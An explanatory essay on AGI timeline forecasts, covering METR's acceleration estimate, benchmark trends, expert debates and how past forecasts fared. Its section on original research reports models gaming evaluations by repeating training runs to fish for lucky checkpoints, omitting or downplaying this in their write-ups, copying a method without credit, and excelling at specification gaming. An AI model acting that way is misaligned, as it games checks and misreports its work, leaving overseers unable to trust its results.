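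Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, so if algorithms caused the whole doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic research in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so Cotra puts the current speed-up in researchers' work at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

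The evidence for this is weaker than the precision of the dates suggests. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. At 1.4, AI's 80% share would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. Outsiders also can't check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a measurement is this unlikely under a model, either one may be wrong, but Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model.

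In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz points out that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates greatly change when events occur.

### Why the dates differ

The effect of changing one input in each of the four calculations, and leaving the others alone, is as follows:

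| Calculation | Input changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Years as trials | First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 | 6% or 30% chance of AGI by 2100 |
| Brain computation | Algorithms twice as efficient every 30 or every 8 months | Transformative AI affordable in 2047 or 2034 |
| Time horizons | Doubling every 7 or every 3.6 months | Year-long tasks in 2030 or 2028 |
| Programmers' uplift | Present uplift of 1.2 or 4 | Automated Coder in 2029 or 2027 |

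The last two calculations give early dates whichever input is used, but those dates are for milestones short of AGI. An AI that writes all of a company's code may still lack the judgement to direct its research, and an AI that can do both may not be able to run a hospital. A forecaster who expects AGI within a year or two of an Automated Coder has to assume that automated research will quickly produce the missing abilities.

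Ege Erdil disputes that assumption in his 2025 essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He argues that AI research depends on experiments and data as well as thinking, so a huge number of automated researchers would soon run short of computing power. He also thinks that success on benchmarks hides how many abilities AI systems still lack, such as pursuing a goal sensibly over a long period, and that developing these abilities will take far more computing power and data from many kinds of work.

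The disagreement about experiments comes down to one input. Suppose the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to

L^a × C^(1−a)

where *L* is the amount of researchers' work, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is the relative importance of the work. Cotra's calculation assumes that *a* is one half, so ten times as much work makes research about 3.2 times as fast. If *a* is 0.2, the same increase makes it only 1.6 times as fast. Erdil's argument can be stronger than this formula allows, because if every idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

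METR's result counts against the strongest version of Erdil's view if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, because experiments may not be limiting progress yet. The median date of 2040 that Erdil gave in his debate with Kokotajlo is now only fourteen years away, but he can accept that AI has sped up research at one company and still expect the remaining problems to take more than a decade.

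Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to choosing between short and long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that the evidence is too weak to support a narrow range, and that people should spread their probability over several decades, with a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts fit this advice better than its headlines did. Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070.

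Ord also points out how much the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. In the version of the essay published by Forethought, he recalls that a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and that many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI within that same period. A self-described sceptic today may therefore expect AGI sooner than an enthusiast did in 2020.

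One common mistake, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is to treat AI research as hill-climbing, the steady improvement of what already exists. Time horizons and uplift measure that kind of improvement well, but they don't show whether AGI will also require a new idea, or how long researchers might need to find one. This is a good reason for forecasts to keep a long tail of later dates even when the measured trends are steep.

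In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He thought such AI was unlikely to arrive within nine months but could not rule it out. METR published its study of Anthropic less than three months later. Someone who shares Ord's view could reasonably respond by moving some probability towards the next few years, without moving all of it to 2027.

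## What current AI systems can do, and how rival experts read it

The evidence on time horizons and programmers' uplift comes mainly from software work. By December 2026 there was also evidence from mathematics, freelance projects, small businesses and machine learning research, and AI's performance across these areas was very uneven. In the same year, AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and nearly emptied the bank account of a café it was managing.

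### Mathematics

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Mathematicians told him that nobody had done this before because most of them thought the conjecture was true, the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was so laborious that one person who started on it gave up.

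More famous results soon followed. In September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, describes two more results from a single week in late November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted separate proofs, five hours apart, that VP differs from VNP. This 47-year-old conjecture is roughly that some easily defined polynomials take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to compute.

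Wiblin recorded his assessment on 3 July, before most of this. The unit distance result hardly changed his timeline, because he already assumed AI would become superhuman at mathematics. He said he would be more impressed by a sudden insight that recast a whole problem. He also said the boom in AI mathematics he had once expected had not arrived, "at least not yet". The boom arrived within five months, so anyone who took the lull as a sign of a limit was wrong.

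### Freelance projects and research tasks

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the rise comes from Fable 5.2 alone, which still falls short of the professional on most projects.

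OpenAI tracks the research tasks that its staff hand to AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

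In an earlier report in the same series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

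The research group Epoch AI also tested six models on eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it uses for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. In an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. However, partial marks can overstate how useful a system is, because a chart with one wrong number may earn most of the marks and still be unusable.

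### Original research

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared each model's improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that described SDPO.

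On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's technique produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by luck. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on these models for research would need people to check every result.

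Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it without acknowledgement, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore struggled both to find a new idea and to carry out a known one. However, SDPO is only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

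MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, drifted from their instructions and were bad at abandoning approaches that had failed. The graders were judging rival answers to their own questions, which might have made them harsh, but harshness alone is very unlikely to explain scores this low.

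AI does produce new ideas when it has an exact score to improve. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. The gains from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came mostly from shortening the training schedule, while Fable started from a stronger program and added new ideas. As the title indicates, Fable also excelled at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

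### Why checkable work comes first

The way companies train their models explains much of this pattern. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Proof checkers and software tests suit this method. But no program can check whether a business strategy was wise, and the results may take a year to appear. Wiblin adds that AI companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because programmers are expensive and better coding speeds up their own research.

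Two small businesses show how AI copes without quick feedback. Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged an electricity supply and usually remembered to order the food. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses are weak evidence of how well AI can run a business. According to Wiblin, the shop's AI manager also gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, which is a more revealing weakness.

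Ease of checking doesn't explain every result, though. Engineers can test inference code automatically, yet OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of those tasks, perhaps because the work requires close knowledge of a large and unusual system. Conversely, Bauschard mentions a historian who used GPT-6 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes, though no program could have checked the answer.

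### Is the gap closing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wiblin thinks that no existing test can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the two kinds of work have no common scale. The main results are these:

| Work | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
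|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified office tasks (OpenAI's GDPval) | AI's answer beats or equals a professional's | About 40% (September 2025) | Over 95% (mid-2026) |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Result at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | Agent finishes without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
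| Simulated vending machine business | Final balance, from $500 | About $1,000 (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (mid-2026); a good human player might make over $60,000 |
| Inventing a training method | Share of the human method's gain | – | 15% |
| Answering the question of a research paper | Score from the original researchers | – | 1/6 and 2/6 |

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, allow a rough comparison of progress across benchmarks. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, AI's odds rose 27-fold in thirteen months, from 2.5/97.5 to 41.3/58.7. On GDPval, which tests short office tasks, they rose at least 28-fold in about ten months, from 40/60 to more than 95/5. By this measure, AI has improved almost as fast at freelance projects as at short office tasks. Its odds on OpenAI's research tasks rose less than threefold in seven months. They would have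 risen sixfold if they had grown as fast as the odds on freelance projects.

This comparison assumes that doubling the odds means the same thing on every test, which nobody has shown. Some of the rise on GDPval may not be real, because people graded the first answers and AI graded the later ones. Still, the freelance results are hard to reconcile with a chasm that is growing everywhere. Those projects are long and varied, but each comes with a client's brief. The chasm may well be growing for work in which choosing the goal is part of the job, but the two tests closest to such work have no earlier results for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should help.

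### Three readings of the same evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed what the evidence implies on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He says present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, "will melt away relatively quickly". On this view, today's failures at open-ended work are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2029, because automated researchers will have fixed them by then. Unless companies slow down substantially, Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI to be in control within a couple of years.

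Patel has moved towards this view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects it by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon do to AI research what it has done to mathematics. He still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Paul Christiano is less certain than Kokotajlo but still alarmed. In an interview with Patel, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

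Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion in which AI keeps finding better algorithms while its supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In Patel's transcript of the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. He thinks there is too little evidence for a higher figure.

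He nonetheless expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The first prediction already looks plausible. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

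Erdil's own dates have also moved. A section of an earlier interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", and *summary of epoch s ai timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. His median for full automation is now 2040. The milestones differ, but full automation is, if anything, harder to reach, so he seems to have brought his forecast forward by at least fifteen years.

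Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date for AGI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They reject the common assumptions that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle and that existing professions and rules are fixed. In their example from medicine, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs quickly. They treat this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, not as proof that AI will change little.

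Kapoor and colleagues build on an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of AI as something like a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously enough to want direct tests of it, and they regard the rejected papers as an early sign that it has not happened. They disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about what very capable AI could do to a society that adapts slowly, while Erdil disagrees with him about the probability of an intelligence explosion.

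### Doubts about present methods

Gary Marcus argues that success on benchmarks is not generality. His argument fits the rejected research papers well but the Remote Labor Index less well, because the Index uses real commissions from many kinds of work. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, the component he thinks language models lack. If he is right, the present approach should stall on tasks that require predicting the results of actions, however well it does in mathematics.

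The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that putting protein folding, chess and translation under one name is a marketing device. That is a fair criticism of how people used the term for decades, but it applies less well to the systems in this dispute, since one family of language models, Claude, has helped with a proof, completed freelance projects and managed a shop.

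Some of the most specific doubts come from people who build these systems and expect rapid progress. In September Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, spoke to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to a Chinese summary by 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman thought AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. Patel also asked what the most likely explanation would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Schulman suggested that models might still lack judgement, so that each new one impresses people at first and then starts to seem dull. Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world.

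O'Neill answered that further progress might need an entirely new method, which existing AI might be unable to invent. He distinguished research that improves a measurable score from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example of open-ended science was the decision to train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, when other researchers hoped to reach general intelligence through games. Optimising an existing score would not have led to that idea.

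### What would change their minds

Few experts would change their minds now if AI proved more theorems. Wiblin already assumes that AI will be superhuman at mathematics, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that progress on verifiable tasks is rapid. Answers to four unresolved questions that Wiblin lists would probably change more minds. He thinks these questions are the main points that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away.

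Wiblin says that outsiders still know very little about whether training on checkable problems improves other work, and that AI companies may know more than they publish. If agents started from only a research question and wrote a paper that expert reviewers accepted, Kapoor and colleagues would have to reconsider the chasm they describe, and Marcus's complaint about controlled conditions would be much weaker. If agents' papers still scored one or two points out of six at the end of 2027, while coding kept improving, Kokotajlo should move his dates later. He could reply that the weaknesses will disappear only once AI research is fully automated, but that would be hard to defend by 2030. Wiblin would change his view considerably if Andon Labs' businesses began to make a profit against human competitors.

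**How many skills does automated research need?** AI might have to match the best researchers at everything, or it might only need to be adequate at some parts of the job while being very fast and very numerous. Anthropic has data on one part of the job, choosing a research direction. In hand-picked cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, Claude Mythos proposed a better one 64% of the time, compared with only 20% where they thought they had chosen well. (AI models judged which direction was better, with some knowledge of how each had turned out.) A large rise in the 20% figure would support Kokotajlo and count against O'Neill's worry. If AI writes all the code by 2028 but companies still depend on people to choose what to investigate, Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 will have failed because AI could not yet make those choices well enough.

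**Are crucial abilities missing?** Wiblin lists crucial abilities that current systems may lack, including learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and original insight. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Learning a job over months is harder. O'Neill says that a model begins to lose earlier abilities after hundreds of small training updates. If a language model improved steadily at one job for half a year without such losses, that would be strong evidence against the view that the present approach needs replacing. If companies could still add lasting skills only by training a new model, Patel would have less reason to expect AI to have experts' abilities in every field by 2030.

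Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether automated researchers would speed up progress much. Wiblin reports a researcher's remark that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet AI has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Anthropic's research staff has also grown from tens to thousands without a radical speed-up. Both suggest that research is held back by computing power for experiments or by the growing difficulty of the problems. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In July, Wiblin had attributed a sudden jump in Claude's abilities to the size of a new model, because the old pace seemed to return afterwards, and he said that a further acceleration would be a big deal.

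The most useful evidence would be how fast a company's AI improves while its chip supply stays roughly constant. If progress kept accelerating for a year under those conditions, Erdil would have to raise his 10–20% estimate considerably. If a company automated nearly all of its research and its progress only doubled, Kokotajlo would have to give up his expectation that superintelligence follows quickly, even if he had been right about the date of automation.

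Kapoor and colleagues could accept either outcome, since their claim is about what happens outside the company. That claim depends on whether bottlenecks still slow change once very capable AI exists. They would have overestimated those bottlenecks if new drugs reached patients in a fraction of the usual time, with little reform of trials or regulators. Kokotajlo would have underestimated the bottlenecks if hospitals, courts and building sites still worked much as they do now after companies had automated research for several years.

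## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many older forecasts can now be checked against what happened, though it is too early to score Kokotajlo's for 2027 or Erdil's for 2040. The results give some idea of how much weight each group of forecasters deserves.

### Early promises and early denials

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner in 30% of five-minute conversations. Language models did this in the 2020s. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved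 within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

The field as a whole was more cautious than the people who made the famous failed predictions. The median computer scientist in Michie's 1972 poll expected to wait fifty years for human-level AI. People who publicly announce a date tend to be bolder than their colleagues, so those predictions are poor evidence of what most researchers believed.

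Predictions of what machines could not do have failed too. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. That same year the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

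A list of such failures makes the sceptics' record look worse than it is, because a claim that machines will *never* do something can be disproved at any time but never confirmed. Sceptics who doubted that machines would do a plumber's job, for example, have not been wrong so far.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection that goes back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Predictions most often put human-level AI about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 (36%) giving a date 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only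 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as amateurs'. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction and not whether that person was an expert. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

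| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate, so it neither supports nor refutes the idea that expertise improves forecasts.

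The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction in every group except "others". It is suspicious because people who said "twenty years" in both 1965 and 2005 can't have been responding much to the evidence. But if AGI ever arrives, people who keep saying "twenty years" will eventually be right. Someone who said it in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is now an ordinary forecast.

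Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of waiting times as the rest, and suspected that recent predictions shared the failed ones' errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the failures were bound to have short waits. A prediction made in 1960 with an eighty-year wait, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

Their more convincing argument is that experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. They also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea and is much harder to predict. Their example of something whose date nobody could sensibly predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was found with AI's help in November 2026.

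### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Survey forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check than dates for HLMI. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Of those he could score, the researchers had dated six too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had not yet beaten the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been confident would happen by then. They had predicted that AI would first write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander's judges thought it did.

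Forecasts in the 2022 survey, which used the same questions, were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had happened before the survey began. A program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast for poker was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

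Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and would have moved six years if they had a fixed wait in mind. This suggests that the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because "five to ten years" happened to be right for many tasks when they said it. The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order of events, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between expected and actual dates across the tasks.

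The forecast date for HLMI doesn't fit this pattern, since it barely moved between the two surveys. But respondents who misjudge which of two tasks is harder for machines are unlikely to reliably predict when machines will be able to do every task.

### The 2022 tournament's AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between subject experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about test scores, and the fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

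| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. The whole set would then have had a 0.2% chance on the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by roughly 65 to 1.

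The experts' optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters about some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

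Across all 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend. Members of the educated public did far worse than either group.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

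Later forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. In October 2026 Todd reviewed predictions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025. His own forecasts for mathematics and coding were higher than those of most panelists, so the first two rows of the table understate how far the panel's forecasts fell below the actual results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
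|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
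| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The time horizon forecasts went out of date almost immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores may come from corrections to the benchmark rather than better models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. But the score had already passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 before the update.

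Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to its earlier pace. He also failed to appreciate that when a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. He thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

One group was better at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluated forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of open-ended machine learning problems. They overestimated the score on a test of software repairs (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated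 it on cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual).

These newsletter readers came closer on FrontierMath than most of the expert panel did several months later. That doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general, because people who expect rapid progress will score well in any year when progress is rapid. The readers also missed by more on questions about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, three times the actual share.

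### A Millennium problem 28 years early

The most striking error was the median researcher's forecast, in December 2024, that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months later, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it the same day.

A median of 2054 doesn't mean that a solution in 2026 was impossible. Suppose a researcher thought the chance of success was the same every year and reached 50% after 29.5 years. The chance of success within 1.75 years would then be

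1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) ≈ 4%

A single result that a forecaster considered 4% likely doesn't prove the method was bad, but this one was in addition to the Olympiad medal, the FrontierMath results and hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

The milestone has arguably been met, though a strict judge might disagree. Grace and colleagues worded it in 2023 as solving such a problem "without more input from humans". Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's 10,000 agents, though they did not contribute as experts on the subject. That coordination is a weak reason to deny that AI solved the problem. The work cost an estimated $10 million or more in computing and electricity, but the question set no limit on cost. Even if the judge waited for a system that needed no coordination,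 it would be surprising if that took until 2054.

Other groups' forecasts were closer but still too slow. The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for solving the problems, said AI was very far from making a serious contribution to them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

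In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who now choose a new test and say nobody ever doubted that AI could pass the old one. His complaint is fair when applied to anyone who treated mathematics as the test, but not to a sceptic like Ege Erdil, who has doubts about AI doing long-running work in the real world.

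### Forecasts that came true late or not at all

Physical tasks have often taken longer than researchers expected. In 2016 the median AI researcher thought a machine would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. In November 2026, Erdil still didn't expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

Some predictions about jobs have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later hospitals were short of radiologists. But most of the forecasters in Todd's review expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he finds they were right. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI can do and still be right about the economy.

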